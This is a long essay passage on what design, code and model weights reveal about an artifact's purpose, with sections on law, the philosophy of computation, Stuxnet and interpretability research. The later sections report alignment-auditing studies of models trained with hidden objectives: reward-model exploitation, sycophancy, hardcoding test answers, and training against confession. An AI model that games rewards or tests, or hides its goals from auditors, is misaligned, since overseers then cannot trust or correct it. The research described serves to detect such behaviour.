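| Area of law | Main test | Effect of a "research only" label |
|---|---|---|
| US drug paraphernalia | Design, or likely use by customers | Little, if the item has no plausible research use |
| US medical products | The firm's objective intent | Evidence that design or distribution can outweigh |
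| EU medical devices | The manufacturer's stated purpose and a medical function | Usually decisive, if the firm's other statements agree |
| EU online search engines | What the service lets users do | None |

The laws differ partly because they guard against different mistakes. Sellers could easily evade a paraphernalia law that accepted every label, while a medical device law that ignored labels could make laboratories pay for certification that protects no patient. Neither approach is right for every product, because design can be much better evidence of purpose for one product than for another.

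Probability makes this more exact. Let *d* be an object's design, and let *A* and *B* be two purposes its maker might have had. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid d)}{P(B \mid d)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(d \mid A)}{P(d \mid B)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely makers with each purpose are to choose that design. Suppose one in ten makers of drug pipes would choose the shape of a bong, but only one in 100,000 makers of vases would, so the fraction is 10,000. Even if vase makers outnumber pipe makers by a hundred to one, the odds are still a hundred to one that the object is a pipe. For a digital scale, the fraction may be close to 1, because suppliers to cooks and to drug dealers would choose much the same design. Examining the scale more closely would not help, but finding out where the shop displays it might.

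The tumour network is more like the bong, because few people have good reason to build a program that scores scans for tumours unless they want to flag tumours. The FDA could therefore use the network's design as evidence against a "research only" label. In the EU, the label might succeed, as it did for ActiveTwo, because a laboratory could use the same network to count tumours in archived scans, so even the Advocate General's exception for solely medical products might not apply. The chip maker's identical file shows that strong evidence can still mislead, but the circumstances would correct the mistake, since the chip maker never offers its file to a hospital.

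The language model is more like the scale. A developer who wanted to help pupils, draft emails or rank job applicants might release the same general model, so its design barely favours one of these purposes over another. Under the likely-use test, it would probably have no primary use. The FDA would have to rely mainly on the developer's statements and the circumstances of distribution, such as a sales campaign aimed at clinics. Under *Snitem*, if a company added a dose checker to a general assistant, the checker could be a medical device without changing the status of the rest of the assistant.

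Design becomes informative about purpose again when a company builds a narrower product around the model. If the interface accepts only CVs and a job description, and returns only a ranked list of names, the product is clearly suited to hiring, even though the weights are the same as in the homework helper.

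## What program code can and cannot show about purpose

A hiring tool is easy to recognise from its interface, partly because the words on the screen are about applicants. Its code may contain little except operations on numbers. Someone with the code can follow every step the computer takes, but philosophers have good arguments that this is not enough to show what a program is for. Historians and engineers have still worked out the purposes of some obscure machines and programs.

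### One gate, two computations

A logic gate is a small circuit that combines signals. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe one with two inputs. Its output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) only when both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, this is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

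| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high = 1 and low = 0 | If high = 0 and low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| **Computation** | | **AND** | **OR** |

The same gate could be useful under either reading. In a factory press, a high voltage might mean that a worker's hand is on a button, so the press closes only when both hands are out of the way. In a fire alarm, a low voltage might mean smoke, so the siren sounds when either of two detectors senses it.

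Some circuits do not have this ambiguity. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it is still a NOT gate after someone swaps the labels. Any circuit built only from parts that are unaffected by the swap also computes the same function either way. But only four of the 16 possible two-input gates are unaffected, and each of those ignores one of its inputs. Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is often no fact about which function a physical device computes. They do not think this is a defect, since it lets one device serve several tasks.

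### What settles the computation

Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* identifies two sources of the ambiguity. People can attach different values to the same physical states, as with the gate, or group the physical states differently.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, explain the second source with a circuit of Shagrir's that controls a robot arm. Its voltages can be low (1–2 volts), medium (3–4) or high (5–6). The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium in every other case. The circuit computes OR if medium is counted as high, and AND if medium is counted as low. Higher voltages stand for 1 in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the labels.

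The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks swapping labels is harmless because it changes an observer's description, not how the circuit works. To group the voltages correctly, he would look at what the circuit is directly connected to, such as its sensors and the arm. He also expects a device to perform its "maximal task", the one that uses every difference among its inputs and outputs. The arm can stay still, move a little or move a lot, so on his view the circuit computes a function with three values, not AND or OR.

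Shagrir answers that the computation depends on what the voltages represent. If the medium output represents movement, the circuit computes OR, and if it represents staying still, the circuit computes AND. The philosopher Frances Egan agrees that facts outside the circuit matter, but argues in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that they are facts about causes, such as how a difference in voltage at the sensors affects what the device does. On her view, we can identify the computation without knowing what the voltages represent.

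Piccinini's rule about maximal tasks has exceptions. Fresco and colleagues point out that the arithmetic unit in a processor has more inputs than most of its jobs require. They propose starting with the device itself and looking beyond it only if ambiguity remains. In their example, an imaginary plankton responds to light much as Shagrir's circuit responds to voltage. Its visual system computes AND if it swims upwards in bright light to find food, but OR if it moves in any light to get away from competitors.

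Piccinini's and Egan's approach is usually enough to identify the computation in ordinary engineering, because an inspector can follow the wires to two buttons or two smoke detectors and see which reading fits. But identifying the computation does not identify its purpose. A gate that computes AND on signals from two buttons might be there to protect a worker's hands or to make sure two officers agree before a vault opens.

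### Chess or the Six-Day War

Software has the same ambiguity. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, describes a simple machine that doubles a row of strokes. If *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, the machine computes 2*n*. Some textbooks use *n* + 1 strokes for *n*, so that a single stroke can stand for zero, and then the machine computes 2*n* + 1. If only the input uses the extra stroke, it computes 2*n* + 2. Rapaport concludes that there is one description of what such a machine does in terms of strokes, and as many further descriptions as there are ways to interpret the strokes.

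In 1978 the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined two computers that go through exactly the same internal steps, although one simulates a game of chess and the other simulates the Six-Day War, the 1967 conflict between Israel and its neighbours. The same number in memory might represent the position of a bishop in one and of a tank brigade in the other. Real cases are less exact, but Rapaport mentions a method for analysing X-ray images of crystals that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications.

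Fodor's example shows that a program's steps do not logically determine its subject, but not that a reader of the code will usually be unable to tell chess from war. A chess program lets the king jump towards a rook if neither has moved before and no piece stands between them. No army has a rule like that, and a realistic simulation of the war would need fuel, weather and several fronts, which chess lacks. Someone could invent a war to match the chess program, but that is a poor reason to doubt that the program is for chess. The program's subject is underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible answers equally well, only if we ignore everything we know about chess and wars.

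Rapaport also asks whether the purpose is part of the program. A program could have the form "To achieve goal *G*, do *P*", or just "Do *P*". The computer scientist Robin Hill prefers the longer form because users need some understanding of the task. Rapaport prefers the shorter one. He recalls following an assistant's instructions to type two numbers and a formula into a spreadsheet, which gave the right sum even though he didn't realise he was adding. *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (Rapaport, 2019) takes the argument further with the example of a program that performs arbitrary arithmetic for no purpose but is still a program.

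Whether a line of code is a bug depends on what the program is supposed to do. Suppose a bank's program contains a line that rejects any applicant with an income below 20,000 euros. The line is correct if the bank's policy sets the limit at 20,000, but the same line is a bug if the policy sets it at 2,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a machine malfunctions if it departs from its program, and a program is flawed if it departs from its specification, the description of what the program should do. The code alone therefore can't show whether it is flawed. Storing a description beside a program isn't enough to make it a specification. According to *Computational Intention*, it has that role because people take it to govern the program.

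Programmers can make a program's purpose clearer by writing the specification into the code. Rapaport's colleague Stuart Shapiro recommends stating a program's goal as conditions that must hold before and after it runs. A program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers could end by checking that its answer divides both and that no larger number does. Anyone who reads this check learns what the programmer wanted, and a computer can run it to test the answer.

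Checking a program's numbers does not show why anyone wanted them. The names in its code are more informative but less reliable, since a programmer can name a routine "detect_fraud" when it only returns a random number. Names and comments also tend to disappear when a compiler translates the program into processor instructions, the only form many inspectors ever see.

Sometimes a fact that seems to be a matter of interpretation can be found in the machine itself. The greatest common divisor of "115" and "20" is 5 in base 10. In base 13, the same digits stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. Two machines could run identical code for the calculation and give these different answers, but Rapaport notes that they would differ in a setting that controls how they read and print digits. An inspector would have to study the whole machine, not just the calculation code, to find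 that setting.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the function it computes has a given property, such as doubling every input. This holds for any property that the functions computed by some programs have and those computed by others lack. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can tell what a program is for by analysing its code, but it is about what programs compute.

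The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose we had a perfect checker for doubling, and wanted to know whether some program *Q* stops on an input *x*. We could write a new program *R* that takes a number *n* and follows two steps:

1. Run *Q* on *x*, and ignore the result.
2. Output 2*n*.

If *Q* stops, *R* doubles every number. If *Q* runs forever, *R* never reaches the second step and outputs nothing. The checker's verdict on *R* could therefore be used to determine whether *Q* stops. No algorithm can determine this for every *Q*, so the perfect checker cannot exist. The same construction works for other properties with small changes.

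The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still understand particular programs. A person can quickly see that "output 2*n*" doubles its input. Engineers routinely prove facts about aircraft control software, partly by writing it in a style that makes such proofs possible. The theorem also does not apply to programs that accept only inputs of limited size and always finish within a fixed number of steps. An inspector could in principle test such a program on every input, although there may be too many in practice.

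More importantly, Rice's theorem does not cover purpose. It covers only properties that two programs computing the same function must either both have or both lack. The hospital's file and the chip maker's file compute the same function, but on most theories they can have different purposes. Suppose an oracle could answer any question about what any program computes, including the questions that Rice proved no algorithm can always answer. It still could not determine which file was for flagging tumours, because its answers would be the same for both.

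To judge a program's purpose, inspectors often start with its behaviour, such as whether a payroll program ever sends money to an unlisted account. Rice's theorem implies that an automatic checker for such behaviour that has to accept every possible program must sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a case or give no answer. A programmer who wants to hide a purpose can exploit this.

### A chip with every connection mapped

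Complete information about a system may also not be enough to understand even how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this by applying popular methods from brain research to a chip that engineers already understand. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical one ran an Atari games console. Another team had removed the casing with acid, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections among some 3,500 transistors, the chip's tiny switches. The map was accurate enough to build a simulation that ran real games. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded what every transistor did.

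They then disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might use, so a transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong is not specific to that game. A game failed if it happened to need the missing operation while starting up.

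The other methods also found patterns that meant less than they seemed to:

- Sorting transistors by their connections produced several "types", though the chip physically has only one.
- Some transistors switched more often after the chip had output pixels of a certain brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct part in setting brightness.
- Average activity in different regions had rhythms like those of a brain. These were by-products of the computation.
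- A statistical test of which regions influence others found some real connections but missed an obvious one in Pitfall.
- Reducing all the activity to six patterns revealed the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy in which transistors form gates, gates form adders, and adders belong to a unit that does arithmetic when an instruction calls for it. The complete wiring map contained this hierarchy, but none of the methods could extract it. Jonas and Kording think they would have done better with a theory of what to look for, since someone who expects an adder can search for one. They would also have learned more from disabling transistors if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation.

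The study tested fairly simple uses of these methods, and only while games were starting, so it doesn't rule out reconstructing the hierarchy from the wiring. It does show that an experiment can identify a part's effects accurately and still suggest the wrong function, if the ability under study is as complicated as starting a game. Even someone who understood the chip perfectly could not tell from it that it was in a games console, because each game is a separate program and the chip's own purpose is to run whatever program it receives.

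### Assuming a competent designer

Dennett recommends starting with a hypothesis about purpose, which the brain-research methods lacked. To find out what an unknown object was for, we should assume that its designer was competent, propose a purpose, and ask whether the object would have served that purpose well. If it would have pitted cherries badly, that is evidence against its being a cherry-pitter. A rival hypothesis should also explain the features that the first could not easily explain. The scholar who denied that the *cerce* was staging for cathedral builders argued that it was an adjustable template, and described a better way the builders could have supported the stones.

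The Antikythera mechanism, the ancient Greek gearwork that Dennett considers almost certainly a planetarium, might at first have been a clock or the machinery inside a moving statue. The gears that drove its Moon pointer show why those guesses are much less convincing. The historian Derek de Solla Price worked out the numbers of teeth in this part of the mechanism. For each turn of the wheel that represents a year, the pointer turns

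$$\frac{64}{38} \times \frac{48}{24} \times \frac{127}{32} = \frac{254}{19}$$

times. Ancient astronomers knew that the Moon goes around the sky, measured against the stars, almost exactly 254 times in 19 years. The wheel with 127 teeth is especially telling. It is awkward to make, and since 127 is a prime number, no combination of smaller wheels could have given exactly the same ratio. A builder who only wanted to move a statue's arm would have had no reason to take such trouble.

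Looking only at what an artifact does best today can give us the wrong idea of its original purpose. Dennett observes that old flat irons, compared with the competition, are now better as bookends than as irons. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks that users decide what an artifact is for and that its inventor is just another user. But anyone who wants to know the original purpose has to compare the object with what else was available when it was made.

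Assuming competence can also mislead, because some designers are incompetent. Dennett imagines an inventor who sets out to make a new alarm clock and produces something useful only as a paperweight. Someone who assumed good design would never guess that it was meant to be a clock. The method is also better at identifying a device's immediate purpose than the reason its owner wanted it. The gears show that the Greek mechanism tracked the sky, but not whether it belonged to a teacher, an astrologer or a rich collector.

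### How analysts found Stuxnet's target

Stuxnet is a computer worm that a security company in Belarus discovered in June 2010. It spread between Windows computers, partly through USB sticks, and did no obvious damage to most of them. Its main attack required Siemens software for programming industrial controllers, the small computers that run motors and valves in factories. Some analysts first suspected its purpose was to steal industrial designs, but they changed their minds as researchers at the security company Symantec and the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner analyzed the code it placed on the controllers.

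One part of this code ran only on a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its power supply. The converters also had to be one of two models, which the code recognised by their identification numbers, and had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second). When these conditions had held for long enough, the code raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then returned it to 1,064. About 27 days later it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz for 50 minutes and again returned it to 1,064.

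The code alone showed that Stuxnet could disrupt a very specific group of fast motors. The analysts needed other evidence to tell what the motors were driving. A register of industrial equipment showed that one of the converter models came from a company in Finland and the other from a company in Tehran. American export rules restricted converters that could exceed 600 hertz because they are useful for enriching uranium. Symantec had also found that about 60% of infected computers were in Iran.

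The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, supplied another connection. It had learned that 1,064 hertz was the normal frequency of the IR-1, the centrifuge that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube, and the IR-1's tube is about 0.1 metres across. The speed of the tube's wall is π times its diameter times the frequency:

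$$\pi \times 0.1 \times 1064 \approx 334 \text{ m/s} \qquad\qquad \pi \times 0.1 \times 1410 \approx 443 \text{ m/s}$$

The institute judged that the higher speed was close to the most that the IR-1's aluminium tube could withstand, so the frequency in the code was high enough to risk damaging the machine. The code also returned the motors to exactly the IR-1's normal speed.

Some group sizes in the code were just as revealing. A separate part, written for a larger Siemens controller and disabled in the version analysts first studied, arranged its targets in six groups of 164, each divided into 15 smaller groups. International inspectors had reported that Natanz linked its centrifuges in sets of 164, each with 15 stages. Six sets make 984 centrifuges, and the inspectors' figures suggested that Iran had taken about 1,000 out of service around the end of 2009.

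Langner's guesses show how much these outside facts mattered. In September 2010 he suggested that the target was Bushehr, an Iranian nuclear power station, and he later interpreted the code for the larger controller as an attack on its turbine. He already had the code but had not yet connected the number 164 with Natanz.

The code also helped to rule out an innocent explanation. A plant's owner might run motors too fast to test them, but would want to see the results. Stuxnet contained routines to record normal readings and play them back during an attack, so the plant's staff would notice nothing wrong. This concealment and the secret way Stuxnet spread make sabotage the only plausible purpose.

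Press reports have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. The code doesn't show whether its makers hoped to delay Iran's nuclear programme, to make an air strike unnecessary, or both. Those are further aims, like a company's wish to increase its market share. Stuxnet's immediate purpose was to damage centrifuges at Natanz without being noticed, and the evidence for that is about as strong as evidence of purpose can be.

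### When code is good evidence

The Moon gears and Stuxnet each fit one task closely and others badly. A worm for disrupting factories in general would not require 33 converters of two particular models, because it would then be useless almost everywhere.

The details that revealed purpose also took effort to produce. Someone had to cut a wheel with 127 teeth, and someone had to find out how Natanz arranged its centrifuges. People rarely go to such trouble without a reason, and details like these are hard to fake. Details that take little effort are weaker evidence. One of Stuxnet's files contained the word "myrtus", left over from the name of a folder on a programmer's computer. Some commentators took it as a reference to the biblical Esther, whose Hebrew name means myrtle. Others read it as "my RTUs", short for remote terminal units, a kind of industrial controller. A programmer could have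 typed the word for either reason, for no reason, or to mislead.

Even a close fit that took great effort to achieve is evidence of purpose only to someone who knows what the artifact fits. A reader who knows no Greek astronomy would see 254/19 only as a ratio. Similarly, someone who had never heard of uranium enrichment could read every instruction in Stuxnet and conclude only that it made some motors run too fast and then too slowly.

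Code is weak evidence of purpose when its routines suit many tasks. A program that sorts rows by a column called "score" could be meant to rank job applicants or football teams. One that encrypts every file in a folder could be meant to protect the files or to extort money from their owner. A combination of such routines may still reveal the purpose. If the encryption program also sends the only key to a stranger's server and displays a demand for payment, protection is no longer a plausible purpose, even though ordinary software also sends data and displays text.

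Inspectors also learn little from code when the behaviour that matters depends on something outside it. An app might download its rules from a server each morning, so its code shows only that it will follow them. Most of a language model's behaviour similarly depends on its trained weights, so a person could understand every line of the code that runs it and still not be able to tell what the model is for.

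## What a model's weights reveal about its purpose

A language model's weights contain most of what its code leaves out, and researchers now have several ways to extract information from them. An inspector might learn what a model can do, how its developers trained it, or which goals it pursues when it acts, but none of these is the same thing as the purpose its makers or users have for it.

Suppose an inspector finds that a model is good at ranking job applicants. On a causal-role theory, ranking them could be the model's function, but only within some larger system. If the developers trained the model on thousands of scored CVs, an etiological theorist will be interested, but will probably also ask why people kept the model afterwards. The inspector might also find that the model steers its conversations towards some outcome, such as high ratings from users. That would be a goal, and if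 functions are defined as contributions to goals, it could help explain what the model's parts are for. It would not show what the whole model is for, just as the toy chess program's goal of winning does not show that the toy is for amusing a child. On an intentional theory, all these findings are only evidence of what somebody wanted.

### Reading a network from a printout

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when given a printed list of a small network's weights, could often identify the task the network had learned. Two other studies that month tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on similar questions.

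In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude on image classifiers much like the tumour network, with about 125,000 weights each. Claude received every weight as text but could not run anything. One classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude noticed that the classifier's last layer treats outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differently from the other six, and it correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in which those four positions are the vehicles.

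Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't affect how well the network works. Claude found the new group but interpreted the classes as if they were still in the usual order. For example, it mistook the aeroplane output for the bird output, and it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted. It also described a network as a classifier of animal photographs when the network actually sorted satellite images of land, with 99.57% accuracy. Most of these results come from single runs.

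In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated most tests several times and found a similar mixture of skill and guesswork. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. In three small language models, it found the component that copies repeated text in all 15 attempts. But all 15 times it said the models had learned from English, although one had learned from computer code and another from Japanese in Roman letters. In another test, Kundu gave networks for four simple control games the same numbers of inputs and outputs. Claude named a moon-landing game in 26 of 28 attempts, usually because that game normally has those numbers.

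Some of these errors may disappear with better readers. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra identified the training language in all six attempts on similar models of their own. But even a better reader could not find the names of a classifier's outputs in the weights, because they are not stored there. The weights determine which output responds to which images, and the word "aeroplane" is in a separate list. Developers often publish that list in a small file alongside the model, but the list is a label, which somebody can omit or get wrong. Without it, a reader would have to work out that an output responds to wings and also know what has wings. To identify the tumour network, a reader would need to know what tumours look like on a scan.

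### Abilities that nobody trained for

It is easier to learn what a network does by running it than by reading its weights. An inspector who tried the tumour network on a public collection of labelled scans would soon see that it gives higher scores to scans that show a tumour. But a network can often do more than its developers trained it to do, so finding one ability doesn't rule out others.

An early demonstration came from Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, who made image classifiers do new tasks without changing any weights. In one task, they placed a small picture of some squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the space around it with a pattern they had computed in advance. They also decided how to translate the answers, so that the name of one fish meant one square and the name of another meant two. A network that had learned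 to name animals and objects could then count squares. If *F* is the unchanged network and *x* is the new input, the answer is

$$h_{\text{out}}(F(h_{\text{in}}(x)))$$

where *h*<sub>in</sub> adds the pattern and *h*<sub>out</sub> translates the result. According to *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), later researchers used image classifiers in this way to sort DNA sequences and to judge the sentiment of sentences. The method usually worked much less well with untrained networks. The flexibility therefore seems to come largely from training, although nobody trained the networks for these tasks.

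The tumour network might also be able to count squares, given a suitable pattern and a way to translate its scores. On a causal-role theory, counting would then be its function in that larger arrangement. This weakens the argument that a network that takes one kind of input and outputs one number can have only one use. It barely affects the argument that the hospital's engineers wanted to find tumours, since training a network on scans would be a strange way to make something that counts squares.

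An inspector can also underestimate what a model can do. Kundu tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, on 500 mathematics problems, and only 6.7% of its answers counted as correct. About 93% ran on until they reached the length limit, mostly repeating themselves, but every answer the model finished was correct. Claude then used a limited number of practice runs to search for a small, helpful change to the weights. Its best edit changed 6,144 of about 752 million weights and raised the score to 58.1%. The edit made the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to stop reasoning and answer.

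A model's behavior also depends on settings outside the weight file. In a separate check on four easy problems, none of the unedited model's 256 answers reached the length limit with its reasoning mode off, but 101 of 256 did with that mode on and slightly different sampling settings. An inspector who has the weights but not the instructions for running them may therefore be testing the model in a configuration its makers never meant anyone to use.

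### Recovering the training data

Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find texts that could replace the missing data. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning and some knowledge of the training procedure.

Let *θ*<sub>0</sub> be the original weights and *θ*<sub>f</sub> the fine-tuned ones. Training on any text *x* would push the original weights in some direction, *g*(*x*). A text is a good candidate if this push agrees with the change that fine-tuning actually made:

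$$\text{score}(x) = g(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (0.3, −0.1). A text that would change them by (0.2, −0.1) scores 0.3 × 0.2 + (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.07. One that would change them by (−0.1, 0.2) scores −0.05, so the method ranks the first text higher. Because the highest-scoring texts tend to be very similar to one another, the program builds a set one text at a time, looking for texts whose combined effect is in the same direction as the fine-tuning change.

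In one test, the fine-tuned model sorted news stories into four topics. The program could choose only from Wikipedia passages, which the fine-tuned model had labelled. Morris and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 of the chosen passages, and it sorted the news with 80% accuracy. Random passages gave 65%, and the real training data 88%. They also ran a test with a language model fine-tuned on web pages and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on random texts gave a perplexity of 3.3, the chosen texts 2.3 and the real data 2.0.

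These are good results for imitating a model, but they are less impressive as a reconstruction of its history. The researchers also measured the distance in meaning between the chosen texts and the real ones. For the web-page model, it was 1.329, compared with 1.331 for random texts. The chosen texts were therefore hardly more like the real data than random texts were, even though they had much the same effect on the weights. An etiological theorist who wants to know what happened during training would need more than a set of texts that could have led to a similar result.

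### What narrow training leaves behind

It may be possible to identify the subject of the training data without recovering any of the texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five word fragments, they took the activations from the middle of the network and calculated the average difference:

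$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a piece of text, *N* is 10,000, *j* is the position of the fragment and *h* stands for the activations there.

The researchers translated these differences in activations into words. Many of the words were about the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". The researchers also added an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about coffee for cat lovers.

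Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out how 33 models had been fine-tuned, and could put five questions to each one and its original. It identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Agents without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the results scored at least four out of five for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for agents without them.

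The comparison model does not have to be the immediate predecessor. In tests with five sets of false facts, the agent did about as well when it used an earlier version that had not yet been trained to chat. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, also start from the difference between two versions, but they train models to describe in words how fine-tuning has changed them.

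Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, meaning that the model learns its training examples too closely. If every example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by favoring baking whatever the text. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned models' activations that carried the trace and replaced it with the original models' values. The models then predicted their training texts less well, and two of the three also became better at predicting unrelated text.

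Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the trace. When half the data was unrelated, no agent averaged more than two points out of five. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The method should therefore work better on a model that a company fine-tuned only on CVs than on a general assistant.

Even a perfect description of narrow training can suggest the wrong purpose. One of the 33 models had been trained on risky financial advice. The agent reported that the model's training favoured speculative, high-return strategies, and received full marks. But the model's makers wanted to study how training on one kind of bad advice can make a model misbehave in other ways, not to give investors bad advice. On an intentional theory, the model is therefore a research specimen. An etiological theorist, who asks why researchers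 keep copying it, will probably say the same. Only someone who bases a model's function on its training alone would say it is for giving risky advice.

### When no earlier version is available

Comparing the open language model with an earlier version would reveal little about its purpose. Its weights were random before its main training, so the comparison would only show that it had learned from text about nearly everything. An inspector may also have to examine a model whose developer has never released the version that preceded fine-tuning.

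Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights without any comparison. They tested whether it could detect hidden behaviours planted in a network, although its training had included only harmless oddities. In a varied test, it gave a network with a planted behaviour a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 81% of the time. In an easier test, it caught 94% of the planted behaviours but wrongly flagged 20% of the clean networks.

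The networks had only about 2,000 weights each, and Kabra and colleagues call scaling to realistic sizes the main open problem. Their method is also better at showing whether a network is unusual than at showing what anyone wanted from it. Inspection can miss some planted behaviours altogether.

### Looking for a hidden goal

The best-known search for a goal inside a language model is an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025. They first taught a model about supposed flaws in the automated raters that developers use in training, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to seek high scores from those raters, even where this did not serve the user. The model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective investigated the model.

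*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The result shows that access helped, but not that the weights alone would have been enough, because the successful teams could also search the data for clues.

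For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator on 56 models, rather than having human teams investigate one. Each model was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or documents describing them, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

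The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had a second AI model write many different openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined or changed the model's activations were less useful. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models that had the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse on average with these tools than with conversation alone.

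A clue is useful only to an investigator who thinks of the right hypothesis. One target model cheated at programming tasks by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. An analysis of its activations found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Ralph Langner was in a similar position with Stuxnet's code before he connected the number 164 with Natanz. Tools can also create false clues. When the researchers altered activations to make the models more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

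Inspecting a model's weights works better when the inspector is told which trait to look for. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of small language models, training one model in each pair to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude was told that one model in each pair was sycophantic, and it identified the right one from the weights in all six attempts. It searched for components that strongly copied letters, on the reasoning that a sycophantic model must copy the letter of the suggested answer. Astra had failed all four attempts at a similar test, possibly with less information. Three pairs are a small sample, and copying a letter is probably easier to detect than most undesirable behaviors.

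Success in these tests does not always mean finding a goal. One AuditBench model becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on, which could be a habit without any aim. Another tries to make users emotionally attached to it, which seems more like a goal. The researchers could describe the difference because they had written the training material, but an outsider would have to infer it.

### One choice and three explanations

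That inference faces a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out in general terms. Suppose a user shows a model a weak business plan. The model can praise the plan or criticise it, and it praises it. At least three kinds of agent would do this:

| Agent | Value it gives to praise | Value it gives to criticism | How it chooses |
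|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always praises, whatever the values |

The rational agent wants to praise the plan. The anti-rational agent wants to avoid praising it but always does the opposite of what it wants. The indifferent agent wants nothing. Let *R* be a reward, which gives each option a value, and let *p* be a planner, which turns a reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and has to find a pair for which

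$$p(R) = \pi$$

More observations will not show whether the model is rational, anti-rational or indifferent. Whatever it does in the next situation, an observer can make all three descriptions fit by giving that action a value of 1 for the rational agent, −1 for the anti-rational one and 0 for the indifferent one.

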